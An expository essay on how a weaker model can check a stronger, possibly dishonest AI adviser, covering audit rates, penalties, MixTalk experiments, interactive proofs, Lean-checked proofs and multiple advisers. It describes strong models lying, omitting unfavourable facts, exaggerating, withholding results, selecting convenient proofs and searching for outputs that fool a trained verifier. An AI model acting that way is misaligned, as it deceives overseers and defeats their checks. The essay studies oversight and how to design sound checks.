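Suppose 20 percent of the work is faulty, and the adviser wants acceptance and can commit to a policy. Without a detector, it approves all the good work and 40 percent of the faulty work, and the receiver earns zero. If a detector catches a share d of false approvals, the adviser can raise the share of faulty work it approves to 0.4/(1 − d) without changing the number of undetected faults among the accepted items. At d = 0.3, it approves 57 percent of the faulty work. The receiver still earns zero until d passes 0.6, where the adviser is already approving all the faulty work. Above 0.6, better detection raises the receiver's earnings, which reach 0.40 at d = 0.8.

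An enemy creates a similar dead zone. Return to a fault rate of 5 percent, and suppose that the receiver accepts unflagged work with probability x when the enemy calls it good and y when the enemy calls it faulty. A flag reveals a lie, so the receiver then does the opposite of what the enemy said. Its expected earnings are

0.95 × min(x, d + (1 − d)y) − 0.5 × max(y, (1 − d)x).

If d is below about 0.47, the receiver's best option is to accept everything, which earns 0.45. Above that threshold, it can guarantee itself (0.45 + 0.5d)/(2 − d), which is 0.47 at d = 0.5 and 0.71 at d = 0.8.

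Real detectors also flag some true statements. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) studies an adviser that always wants the receiver to guess wrong, with a detector that misses some lies and raises some false alarms. It finds that a detector tuned to catch most lies encourages more honesty than one tuned to avoid false alarms. In its numerical results, the receiver does best when the two error rates are equal, and a more accurate detector sometimes benefits the adviser.

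Lying may also hurt the adviser even if nobody catches it. Kartik gives three reasons: audits may lead to penalties, falsifying evidence takes effort, and some people dislike lying. In the budget example, where the adviser wants b more than the job needs, his model subtracts k × (claim − truth)² from the adviser's payoff.

In the equilibria that Kartik studies, almost every adviser exaggerates and the receiver corrects for it. The exaggeration is

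claim − truth = (b/k) × (1 − e^(−k × claim/b)).

With b = 0.04 and k = 1, the exaggeration is about 0.04 for all but the smallest claims. The receiver subtracts it and recovers the exact need. An adviser that truthfully reported 0.50 would get only 0.46, so it exaggerates even though exaggerating carries a penalty and doesn't mislead the receiver. The receiver can't recover the exact need for the largest jobs, because no claim can exceed 1. The adviser claims the maximum for every job that needs more than about 0.945, so the receiver can't tell these jobs apart. The receiver's average loss is about 0.00001, compared with 0.0132 when lying carries no penalty.

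A penalty for lying can make even a strongly biased adviser useful. At b = 0.5, cheap talk conveys nothing and the receiver loses 0.083. With k = 1, the adviser reveals every need below about 0.39 and the loss falls to about 0.019. Even partial training against lying could be valuable, but the receiver has to know b/k to correct the claims. If it expects an exaggeration of 0.04 and the true figure is 0.20, most of its grants will be 0.16 too large.

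### How many claims to audit

The weak model can deter lying by auditing claims at random. Suppose the strong model gains 1 when the weak model accepts faulty work that the strong model called sound, loses 4 if an audit exposes the lie, and gets 0 if it admits the fault. If the weak model audits a share p of claims that work is sound, the strong model gains (1 − p) − 4p = 1 − 5p on average from a lie. Auditing one claim in five reduces that gain to zero, and auditing slightly more makes honesty strictly better for the strong model.

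Now suppose each audit reduces the weak model's payoff by 0.1. If the weak model commits to auditing one in five of the claims that work is sound, the strong model reports every fault. Audits then reduce the weak model's payoff by an average of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.019 per item. It earns 0.931, close to the 0.95 it would earn if it knew the truth without auditing.

These audits never find anything, so a weak model that decides case by case would stop running them, and the strong model would start lying again. An audit takes 0.1 from the weak model's payoff and saves 10 if the item is faulty, so it is worthwhile only if at least 1 percent of the items called sound are faulty. In equilibrium, exactly 1 percent of them are faulty, the strong model lies about roughly 19 percent of the faulty work, and the weak model still audits one claim in five.

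| The weak model's practice | Share of faulty work called sound | Earnings per item |
|---|---|---|
| Never audit, accept everything | all | 0.450 |
| Decide on each audit case by case | 19% | 0.854 |
| Audit every claim that work is sound | none | 0.855 |
| Commit to auditing one such claim in five | none | 0.931 |

Without commitment, the weak model does no better than if it audited every claim. A larger penalty does not help either. Raising it from 4 to 9 cuts the audit rate from one in five to one in ten, but 1 percent of the work called sound is still faulty, because that share depends only on the audit's cost and the harm a fault does. A developer should be able to arrange commitment easily by having a program choose items to audit at random, without the weak model's input. The developer then has to resist cutting the audits after months of clean results.

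The calculation assumes that an audit always finds a fault if there is one. If a weak auditor finds only half of the faults, it has to audit two claims in five to deter lies. If it finds fewer than one fault in five, even auditing every claim will not deter them. Work that comes with a proof the weak model can check in full avoids this problem.

The required audit rate also depends on how much the adviser gains by lying. If a lie gains it g and the penalty for being caught is P, the required rate is g/(g + P). A strong model that gains 100 from one lie and risks a penalty of 4 would have to be audited 96 percent of the time. Modest audit rates can therefore deter routine exaggeration, but they can't be relied on to deter a single lie that gains the adviser a lot.

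### What could serve as a penalty for a model

A penalty deters a model only if it lowers the payoff the model actually acts on, and the developer can't observe that payoff. Rejecting the item in question is not enough, because the strong model would also have lost it by being honest.

The weak model could also punish an exposed lie by rejecting other work. If the strong model's goal is to get its work accepted, rejecting four good items after each exposed lie amounts to a penalty of 4. As long as the threat works, the weak model seldom has to carry it out and so loses little good work. But an enemy's goal is to get good work rejected, so this punishment would reward it for lying.

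Developers could also stop using a model they catch lying. This gives the model a reason to be honest if it needs future opportunities to reach its goal, but not if the lie alone could achieve it. Lowering the model's reward in training is the most direct option, because it changes later behavior whatever the model wants now. But it applies only to lies someone catches, so it may favor lies that are harder to detect. Penalties are probably most useful against a strong model with an ordinary bias toward getting its work approved.

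### How language models spend a limited number of checks

Mahmud and colleagues built a game called MixTalk to test how language models handle partial checking. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car. Each fact has a value from 0 to 4, and only half of the facts are checkable. The sender chooses which values to state, takes a small penalty for each, and adds a short written argument. The receiver may make between two and eight checks, depending on the version, and takes a penalty for each. It then estimates every value. The receiver is rewarded for accurate estimates, while the sender is rewarded for accurate estimates of some facts and high estimates of others. If a perfectly reliable check contradicts one of the sender's claims, the sender loses its whole reward for that round and still takes the penalties for its claims.

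Five models played both roles against one another. The results for receivers in the 12-fact version were:

| Receiver | Accuracy | Spending on checks | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast-Reasoning | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 |

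GPT-4.1-mini, the only one of the five models that does not reason before answering, had by far the lowest payoff because it spent so much on checks. Its final estimates were about as accurate as the others'. Some of that accuracy may have come from the extra checking, so the result doesn't show that it could judge equally well with fewer checks. In the 24-fact version, its spending fell to 0.74, but its payoff was still only 0.02.

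Simple guidance about how much to spend on checking can help. Mahmud and colleagues told the Grok receiver how often the best receivers had checked each kind of claim, and suggested a limit of 1.25 times their average spending. In the 24-fact version, the Grok receiver's checking costs fell by almost 19 percent and its payoff rose by about 6 percent, with no loss of accuracy. A developer could set such a limit for a weak model, much as it could fix an audit rate.

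Despite the penalty, Kimi-K2-Thinking often misstated facts that the receiver could check. This worked well in the 12-fact version, where it had the highest average payoff of any sender (0.53), but less well in the 24-fact version, where receivers caught it more often. GPT-4.1-mini told no lies as a sender and still had a payoff of 0.47 in the 12-fact version, so lying brought a fairly small advantage.

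To isolate the effect of checking, Mahmud and colleagues had the Grok sender and the GPT-5-mini receiver replay the game under different rules. With no checks, the sender lied and exaggerated much more. When the receiver automatically learned the truth of anything the sender stated, most of the lies disappeared and the sender left out unfavorable facts instead. The receiver was most accurate with full verification and least accurate with none. These results come from a single pair of models, but the shift from lying to omission is what we would expect from the theory when statements are verifiable and the sender can stay silent without penalty.

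Senders in MixTalk could leave facts out fairly safely. In the 12-fact version, receivers lowered their estimates of unstated facts only slightly, whereas unraveling requires them to assume the worst. Some leniency was reasonable, because each statement reduced the sender's payoff, which gave it an innocent reason to leave facts out. A developer could remove that reason by requiring the strong model to answer a fixed list of questions, with no penalty for answering. The weak model could then treat an unanswered question as a sign that the answer is unfavorable.

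### Why cheaper checks can leave receivers knowing less

Better checking tools help a receiver if the adviser's messages stay the same, but the adviser may respond by providing less information. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2026) shows that the lost information can outweigh the benefit of easier checking.

In their model, a sender wants an audience to accept something and commits in advance to a public test of its quality. A more informative test costs the sender more. Each receiver sees the test result, decides whether to pay a private cost to learn the truth, and then accepts or rejects.

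Suppose that 20 percent of items are good, a wrong decision in either direction costs a receiver 1, and receivers accept an item if it is at least 50 percent likely to be good. A test costs the sender 2.5 times the variance of the beliefs it produces. If the receivers' checking costs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.83, the sender's best test identifies three-quarters of the bad items. Half of the remaining items are good, and 60 percent of receivers find it worthwhile to check them. If checking costs fall to between 0 and 0.5, the sender's best choice is to run no test.

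| | Costlier checks | Cheaper checks |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which a receiver checks | 24% | 40% |
| Cases in which it knows the truth before acting | 84% | 40% |
| Wrong decisions | 8% | 12% |
| Average loss, including the cost of checking | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Cheaper checks reduce what the sender gains from testing, so it drops the test. The receivers then check more often but know much less, because their own checks do not replace the test. More of them discover the bad items that the test would have let through, and some find good items without any test. The sender also ends up worse off than before, but paying for the test would leave it even worse off.

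Lukyanov and Safaryan prove that the result survives when receivers' standards for acceptance differ slightly, but it does not hold everywhere in their model. If the sender needs few enough resources to produce public information, making checks easier can lead it to run a more informative test. The perverse case also requires a sender that uses its own resources to inform others and can choose how much information to provide.

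A strong model could be in a similar position if its training rewards short answers, since each explanation would then lower its reward. A developer who gives the weak model better tools should therefore set in advance how much evidence the strong model must supply. The developer should also measure how often the weak model reaches the right decision, since the weak model can make more checks and still decide worse.

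## When can a weak receiver verify work it could not have done?

Audits and partial checks leave some claims untested, so the receiver still relies on the adviser having something to lose by lying. A complete check removes that reliance, and it can take little computation when the receiver has all the relevant facts and lacks only the computing power to work out the answer. For example, a weak model may be unable to find the two prime factors of a very long number, but it can easily multiply two proposed factors and compare the product with the original number.

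### What soundness settles and what it leaves to the adviser

Computer scientists call the adviser the prover and the receiver the verifier. A proof system needs soundness, which limits how often a false claim passes, and completeness, which limits how often an honest adviser's true claim fails. In the standard definition that Hammond and Adam-Day use, the two error rates must add up to less than 1.

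Soundness holds for every possible adviser, so a receiver can believe a proved claim just as safely whatever the adviser's bias b or probability of honesty α.

The adviser still decides whether to prove anything, and its motives matter there. Suppose that every good item has a proof that it is good and every faulty item has a proof that it is faulty, and that the weak model can check both kinds without error. With 5 percent of the work faulty, its earnings per item depend on which proof it asks for:

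| Receiver's rule | Honest adviser | Adviser that wants acceptance | Enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only work proved good | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Reject only work proved faulty | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

An enemy withholds its proofs in both cases. The receiver then loses all the good work under the first rule, but under the second it does as well as it would have without advice. A receiver is therefore safe in the worst case if it keeps to its default action until it sees a proof that justifies changing it, and it doesn't need to know α. If the proofs of faults have a soundness error of δ, the receiver can lose at most another 0.95δ.

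The first rule is better if the developer is fairly sure the strong model only wants its work accepted. When 20 percent of the work is faulty and the receiver rejects by default, there is no conflict, because accepting only proved work is also the rule that is safe in the worst case.

### Checking a matrix product

Suppose the strong model multiplies two n × n matrices, A and B, and reports the product C. The standard method takes about n³ multiplications. Freivalds's algorithm lets the weak model check C with far fewer. It draws a random list r of n zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. This requires multiplying a matrix by a list three times, and each multiplication takes about n² steps.

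If C is correct, the two results always agree. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has at least one nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. The test misses the error only if every entry of Dr is zero. Entry i of Dr is D_ij × r_j plus terms that don't involve r_j, so changing r_j from 0 to 1 changes the entry by D_ij. At most one of the two values can therefore make it zero, and the test misses the error with probability at most 1/2. After k rounds with fresh random lists, the probability is at most 2⁻ᵏ.

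For n = 10,000, computing the product by the standard method takes 10¹² multiplications. Twenty rounds of checking take about 6 × 10⁹ steps, roughly 170 times fewer, and the probability that a wrong answer passes all twenty rounds is less than one in a million.

Many researchers expected that some undiscovered method could multiply matrices in barely more than n² steps, in which case checking a product would have been little faster than computing it. In November 2026, OpenAI released a preprint with a proof that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026) outlines the argument in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, and notes that OpenAI's version in Lean, a computer proof checker, covers methods that add, subtract and multiply but do not divide. On that result, the check takes fewer steps, for large enough matrices, than any such method of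 computing the product. Such a result is unusual, because for most problems the gap between solving and checking depends on nobody having found a fast way to solve them.

The receiver has to draw r after the strong model has committed to C. If the strong model had access to r beforehand, and r had a zero in position j, the model could change every number in column j of C without the test detecting it.

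### Questioning an adviser about a sum too long to compute

Most hard problems have no single equation that the receiver can test. For many of them, the receiver can instead ask a series of questions in which each false answer forces the adviser to give another false answer. The sum-check protocol is the basic example.

Suppose a program has three on/off settings, x, y and z, and works exactly when (x or y) and (not-y or z) is true. The strong model says the program works for five of the eight combinations, but it works for only four. The weak model could catch the error by trying all eight, but with 100 settings there would be about 10³⁰ combinations to try.

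The first step is to write the condition as a polynomial that equals 1 when the program works and 0 when it doesn't:

g(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)(1 − y + yz).

The claim is now that g adds up to 5 over all eight combinations. Both sides do arithmetic modulo a prime, here 101, so every number lies between 0 and 100.

1. The receiver asks for the sum over y and z with x left open. The true answer is 2x + 1. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 4, so an adviser that has claimed 5 can't give it. It has to send something false, such as x + 2, whose values add up to 5.
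2. The receiver picks a random number between 0 and 100 for x, say 30. The adviser's formula gives 32 and the true one gives 61. Two different straight lines meet at most once (here at x = 1), so the lie had only a 1 in 101 chance of turning into a truth.
3. The adviser must now defend 32 as the sum of g(30, y, z) over y and z. The receiver asks for this sum with y left open, checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 32, and picks a random y. The true formula is (30 − 29y)(2 − y), a quadratic, and a false quadratic agrees with it in at most two places.
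4. The receiver does the same with z. It then has a random number for every setting, so it can calculate g at that point by itself and compare the result with what the adviser's last formula gives.

A false claim passes only if one of the random numbers is a value where a false formula agrees with the true one. The probability of this is at most (1 + 2 + 1)/101, or about 4 percent. With 100 settings, the prime has to exceed 2¹⁰⁰ so that different counts stay distinct. The probability of error is then below 10⁻²⁷, even if each setting appears to the tenth power. The weak model reads 100 short formulas and evaluates g once.

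Building on this idea, Shamir showed in 1992 that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no questions that a receiver with limited time can settle by questioning an all-powerful adviser it does not trust. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer could answer with limited memory but unlimited time, such as whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length. Without randomness and questioning, the receiver could check only claims that have a short written proof, the class known as NP. Because PSPACE is symmetric, the adviser can prove a correct "no" as well as a correct "yes," so the receiver can ask for whichever proof would justify changing its default.

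The theorem is less useful in practice than it sounds, because it puts no limit on the honest adviser's work. In the sum-check protocol, an honest adviser may have to add up 2¹⁰⁰ terms. The protocol is still sound, but no real model could do that much work, so the receiver would reject true claims along with false ones. Researchers therefore look for "doubly efficient" proofs, in which the honest adviser's work is also feasible and ideally takes little more computation than finding the answer.

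### Claims about what the data show

A strong model may also offer a rule it has learned from data, such as a way to predict which pieces of code are faulty. The rule's error rate is easy to measure, because about 1,060 fresh labeled examples are enough to estimate it to within 5 percentage points with 99 percent confidence, no matter how complicated the method that produced the rule.

It is harder for the receiver to check whether a much better rule exists. If the strong model's rule is wrong 20 percent of the time, the data may be noisy, or the strong model may be holding back a rule that is wrong only 5 percent of the time. The receiver can't tell these cases apart by testing unless it knows that a near-perfect rule exists.

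In PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification, the receiver uses an adviser's help to find a rule whose error is close to the lowest in a given class. An honest adviser must be able to bring this about with high probability, and no adviser, however powerful, should have more than a small chance of getting a much worse rule accepted. The receiver should also need less data, or a weaker kind of access to data, than it would need to learn the rule itself. Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, credit the idea to a 2021 paper by Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff.

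One of the classes is parity rules. Each rule selects some of n yes/no features and bases its prediction on whether an odd or even number of them are "yes." With 100 features there are 2¹⁰⁰ such rules. Gur and colleagues found a way for the receiver to estimate how well the best parity rules fit the data without finding out which rules they are. The strong model then only has to name them. If it names worse ones, the receiver will measure a fit below its estimate.

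With an adviser's help, the receiver can find a nearly best parity rule from a constant number of random examples, regardless of the number of features, n. Without an adviser, the number of labeled examples it needs grows with n, even if it can choose which inputs to have labeled. Gur and colleagues also cover rules that depend on only k of the n features, for which the number of examples needed with an adviser grows in proportion to 2ᵏ and again does not depend on n.

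They also show why the honest adviser's efficiency matters. If the adviser has unlimited computing power, a constant number of labeled examples is enough for *any* class of rules, and the setting becomes trivial.

### When an untrusted adviser saves the receiver nothing

PAC verification works because the receiver can test what the adviser names, so an adviser with nothing to name may be no help. Suppose the strong model has read a log of a million entries, each of which should read "OK." If one entry is bad, an honest adviser can name it, and the weak model needs to check only that entry. If the log is clean, an honest adviser can only report that it found nothing, and a dishonest adviser could give the same report to hide a bad entry. The weak model would have to read 990,000 entries itself to have a 99 percent chance of finding a single bad one, just as it would without an adviser.

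Caro, Eisert and colleagues (2024) prove in *Interactive proofs for verifying (quantum) learning and testing* that this happens in many settings. They study tasks in which the receiver must tell one particular "accept" case from many "reject" cases, as well as related learning problems, and they count how often the receiver has to consult the data. The argument for the log carries over to such tasks. Since the accept case is known in advance, the receiver could write the honest adviser's side of the conversation itself. If a conversation with a real adviser let it consult the data less often, so would one that it made up.

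Caro and colleagues' main application is to quantum measurement. Suppose a device must decide whether an unknown quantum state is pure or completely random. If it can measure two copies of the state together, it needs a constant number of copies, whatever the state's dimension d, but if it can measure only one at a time, the number grows at least as fast as √d. Ordinary messages from an untrusted party with the better device can't reduce that number, though some protocols do help when the two sides can exchange quantum states.

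The limit applies when the receiver lacks data, not when it lacks computing power. In Freivalds's check, the receiver holds A, B and C, which are enough to determine whether AB = C. A receiver that has seen only part of the data may not have enough to settle its question. The hardest kind of claim for an adviser to prove to such a receiver is that nothing is wrong.

### What a trained verifier gives up

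The proofs so far require a claim that can be stated exactly in mathematical terms. Much of what a strong model produces, such as code written to a loosely worded request, can't be stated that way. Researchers have therefore tried to train a neural network as the verifier. Anil and colleagues introduced this approach in 2021 as "prover-verifier games," and Hammond and Adam-Day generalized it as "neural interactive proofs."

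In their framework, the verifier is rewarded for giving the correct answer. It can't solve the task alone but the prover can, and the two have partly conflicting goals. The verifier learns how to question the prover from a set of examples with known answers. The researchers apply the framework to a toy problem about graphs and to a task in which language models judge whether code meets its specification.

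Training is meant to lead the two networks to an equilibrium that is also a valid proof system. Hammond and Adam-Day show that this can fail in the simplest version, where the prover sends one message and the verifier then decides. They construct a problem that has a valid proof system, but for which being an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a pair of strategies to be valid. This led them to design games with several rounds of questions. With ideal players, the verifier can check claims in NP from one message and claims in PSPACE over several rounds, but trained networks may fall well short of ideal players.

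Another weakness is that most machine learning minimizes the average error over examples, whereas soundness concerns the worst case. Suppose a trained verifier has a low average error and wrongly accepts only one faulty program in a thousand. If the strong model has a copy of the verifier, or can imitate it well, it can test a thousand different faulty programs and submit one that passes. If the verifier's mistakes are independent, at least one will pass 63 percent of the time. The strong model can't search this way against Freivalds's check, because the receiver draws its random numbers after the strong model has answered. Even if the strong model could submit a thousand wrong products, each facing twenty rounds, the probability that any would pass is below 0.1 percent.

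Training a verifier against an adversary helps somewhat. According to Hammond and Adam-Day, in 2024 Kirchner and colleagues trained both sides of a one-message game over several rounds of reinforcement learning. The helpful prover became more accurate, and the verifier became more robust to attack. This is encouraging for the attacks that occurred, but it doesn't rule out that a stronger prover could later find others that work.

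Where a task allows it, I would expect the safer design to be one that keeps the verifier fixed and trains only the adviser.

In 2024, Amit and colleagues trained "self-proving models" to convince a hand-built verifier that their outputs are correct. If training goes badly, a model fails to prove true claims, but false claims do not become any easier to prove.

### Proof assistants as trusted receivers

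The most successful weak receiver at present is probably a proof checker. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models write mathematical statements and proofs. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a small trusted component called the kernel checks each finished proof, so soundness does not depend on the much larger software that helped produce it. A separate program, on another machine if necessary, can check the proof again. The kernel uses no randomness and does not interact with the proof's author, and unless it has a bug, it never accepts an invalid proof.

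In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The theorem implies that a quantum computer answering yes-or-no questions about random inputs cannot do so with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that a research system running a non-public Anthropic model had a complete proof on the third day of a run, and that the proof checker Lean then accepted the proof.

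Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that he believed the proof although he did not yet understand it, because it had a Lean certificate and other experts had gone through the argument. Lean could establish that the theorem was true, but people still had to work out why. Four of those experts published an exposition, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), a day after PSI's announcement, with help from Anthropic's public models.

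Even a checker this simple can need a lot of computing power. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that an ordinary computer ran out of memory compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The kernel may also contain errors, and the post mentions one that affected soundness. Checking a proof with several independently written kernels reduces that risk.

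The record so far favors formal proofs. Xena counted 722 papers in OpenAI's October 2026 release, some with Lean code. OpenAI later withdrew three because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

### Does the formal statement match the question?

Lean certifies that a formal statement follows from its axioms, but someone still has to check that the statement means what the reader thinks it means. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake would be noticed because no one could prove the statement, so a mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous.

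Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote a Lean version of Goldbach's conjecture that can be proved but does not match the conjecture. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. Karazoupis used this to replace "equals" with a condition that the primes 3 and 3 satisfy for every even number from 6 up. The proof passed all six kernel checks, but 3 + 3 gave the right total for only one of the 999,998 even numbers tested.

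Mismatches also arise without any intent to mislead. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and adds that OpenAI never claimed it did. In one case, the paper proves a conjecture from 1960, but the Lean code covers only a corollary. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily assume that the whole result had been checked.

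The written explanation that accompanies a certificate may be wrong too. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a true statement about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, with a proof that factored it incorrectly, to translate into Lean. The chatbot instead produced a correct proof with the right factors, and Lean accepted it. They also found that one lemma in OpenAI's paper on the Navier-Stokes equations makes a stronger claim than the closest Lean result. Neither finding casts doubt on the theorems that Lean checked, but a weak model should not treat a strong model's explanation as verified just because the theorem is.

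Some statements are much harder to check than others. Asher (2026) notes in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* that the final statement in Anthropic's proof takes a few lines and matches the one in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library. At the other extreme, Xena points to the classification of finite simple groups, whose formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. A weak receiver might be no more able to judge those definitions than to find the proof.

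The simplest protection is for the receiver's side to write the formal statement before the strong model begins, using definitions that people have already checked. The strong model then cannot influence how the question is translated. Mathlib contains such formal statements for several famous problems, and a tool called Comparator can confirm that the finished proof establishes exactly the given statement. Writing the statement is much easier for a well-known conjecture than for a requirement such as "the code is secure," where the specification may take most of the effort.

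Even an accurate formal statement may not answer the question people care about. In late November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Lean had checked the proofs. Many readers wanted to know whether this encryption was still safe, and Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) explains that the new quantum algorithms do not break it. The theorems describe how an attack's running time grows as problems get larger, which does not determine whether the attack is practical at the sizes in use. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) makes the same point and links to Anthropic's list of differences between the formal versions and the papers.

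### Why this result and not another?

Checking a proof also doesn't show the receiver what the adviser chose not to prove. Aaronson was surprised that the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture was missing from OpenAI's October release, since he assumed the company had tried it. An outsider could not tell whether OpenAI had failed, had not tried or was holding the result back. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote in late November that he was virtually certain labs had unpublished discoveries about cryptography. Labs have good reasons to be careful with such discoveries, but a strong model could withhold results for reasons of its own.

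True, fully proved claims can provide almost no evidence that work is good if the strong model chooses which claims to prove. Suppose a piece of work has a 5 percent chance of being faulty. Good work has all of 20 desirable properties, while faulty work has each of them with probability 1/2, independently. The strong model proves that the work has five of these properties. If the weak model picked the five, faulty work would pass only 1 time in 32, and the proofs would lower the probability of a fault to about 0.16 percent. If the strong model picked them, the probability would stay at almost exactly 5 percent, because faulty work has at least five of the properties 99.4 percent of the time.

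The weak model should therefore decide which claims need proof before the strong model shows what it can prove. That may be enough for a fixed specification. It does not help with a danger that only the strong model has identified, because the weak model cannot request a proof about it.

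## Do several advisers reveal more than one?

If one strong model withholds information about a danger, a second may have the same information and an incentive to disclose it. How much a second adviser helps depends mostly on how the two advisers' aims differ and whether the weak model can check anything when they disagree.

### Two advisers on one issue

In the computing-budget example, a single adviser that wants 0.04 more than the job needs leaves the receiver with a loss of 0.0132. Suppose the receiver instead asks two such advisers, which both know the need and report at the same time, and grants the lower figure. Neither adviser can gain by lying if the other tells the truth. Reporting a higher figure changes nothing, because the receiver grants the other adviser's figure. Reporting a lower one shrinks a grant that the adviser already finds too small. The receiver therefore learns the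 exact need.

The rule is fragile, though. If both advisers add 0.04, both get exactly what they want. And if they sometimes misread the need, the receiver will tend to pick the report that is too low.

If one adviser wants a larger grant and the other a smaller one, the receiver can threaten to answer any disagreement between their reports with a grant that both would hate. Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, credit Krishna and Morgan with first showing, in 2001, that a receiver with several advisers can always learn the truth if the range of possible states is large enough. But such threats work only if honest reports always match, and once advisers make even small mistakes, a mismatch no longer proves that anyone lied.

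The direction of the biases matters more when the advisers speak in turn. In the standard model, consulting both always helps if their biases are in opposite directions and never helps if they are in the same direction. An adviser that wants less has a reason to challenge an inflated request, while one that also wants more can leave it unchallenged. Allowing a rebuttal can even lead the advisers to reveal the whole truth.

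Opposite aims are not enough, however, when the weak model can only accept or reject. Suppose one strong model tries to get every item accepted, another tries to get every item rejected, and the weak model can check nothing. Their reports conflict when the first gives its usual report for good work and the second gives its usual report for faulty work. If the work is good, the second model can create this conflict by lying, so in equilibrium the conflict must not make acceptance less likely than it normally is for good work. If the work is faulty, the first model can create the same conflict, so the conflict must not make acceptance more likely than it normally is for faulty work. The weak model must therefore accept faulty work at least as often as good work, and it earns no more than the 0.45 it would earn without advice.

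### Asking each adviser about the other's issue

Two advisers can reveal much more when there are two issues. Suppose a receiver must decide how much computing time and memory to give a job. Adviser 1 wants the job to have more time than it needs but only the memory it needs. Adviser 2 wants it to have extra memory but no extra time. The receiver asks adviser 1 only about memory and adviser 2 only about time. Neither adviser can influence the amount it is biased about, so both do best to tell the truth, however large their biases are.

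*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) proved that a similar method works for almost any pair of biases. Suppose adviser 1 wants 0.2 more time and 0.1 more memory than the job needs, and adviser 2 wants 0.1 more time and 0.2 more memory. The receiver asks adviser 1 for the time plus twice the memory, and adviser 2 for twice the time plus the memory. If the job needs 0.5 of time and 0.4 of memory, the true answers are 1.3 and 1.4, and the receiver can use them to solve for both needs.

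Adviser 1 has no reason to lie. Adviser 2's answer fixes the sum of the memory and twice the time, so adviser 1 can get more time only by giving up twice as much memory. Trading in either direction brings it no closer to what it wants. For example, if it said 1.6 instead of 1.3, the receiver would grant 0.4 of time and 0.6 of memory, and adviser 1's squared loss would double from 0.05 to 0.10.

The method fails if the two biases point in the same direction or in exactly opposite directions, because both advisers would then get the same question. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* states this condition in its working-paper version, for squared losses and simultaneous reports.

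The receiver needs to know the directions of the biases but not their sizes. If the adviser that seemed neutral about memory secretly wants 0.05 more of it, the receiver will grant 0.05 too much. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, allow for uncertainty about both the directions and the sizes. They find that whenever a fully revealing equilibrium exists, there is also a fully revealing one that punishes small deviations only slightly.

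Both advisers must also know the state, and they must not coordinate. The range of possible states matters because a lie can produce an impossible combination. If adviser 1 answers 1.3 and adviser 2 answers 0.5, their answers imply that the job needs −0.1 of time. The receiver then knows that someone lied but not who, and there may be no grant that would have deterred both. *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015) credits this point to Ambrus and Takahashi (2008).

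### What happens when advisers make mistakes

According to Lai and colleagues, Battaglini showed that full revelation survives small errors in what the advisers observe if the range of states has no limits, but Levy and Razin showed in 2007 that it fails when the information has a different structure. For example, jobs that need more memory may also tend to need more time. If adviser 2 is sometimes wrong about time, the receiver should then use the memory report to improve its estimate of time. Suppose every extra 0.1 of reported memory adds 0.01 to the time grant. An adviser biased toward 0.2 more time then acts as if it also had a bias of about 0.02 on memory, and exact reporting fails as it does with a single biased adviser.

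Ambrus and Lu found a way around some kinds of error by splitting even a single issue into two questions that mean little separately. In the computing-budget example, the receiver could divide the range from 0 to 1 into 100 cells and give each a two-digit label. Adviser 1 reports only the first digit and adviser 2 the second. The labels might run 00, 11, 22, ..., 99, then 01, 12, 23, ..., 90, then 02, 13 and so on. Any two cells with the same first digit or the same second digit are then at least nine cells apart.

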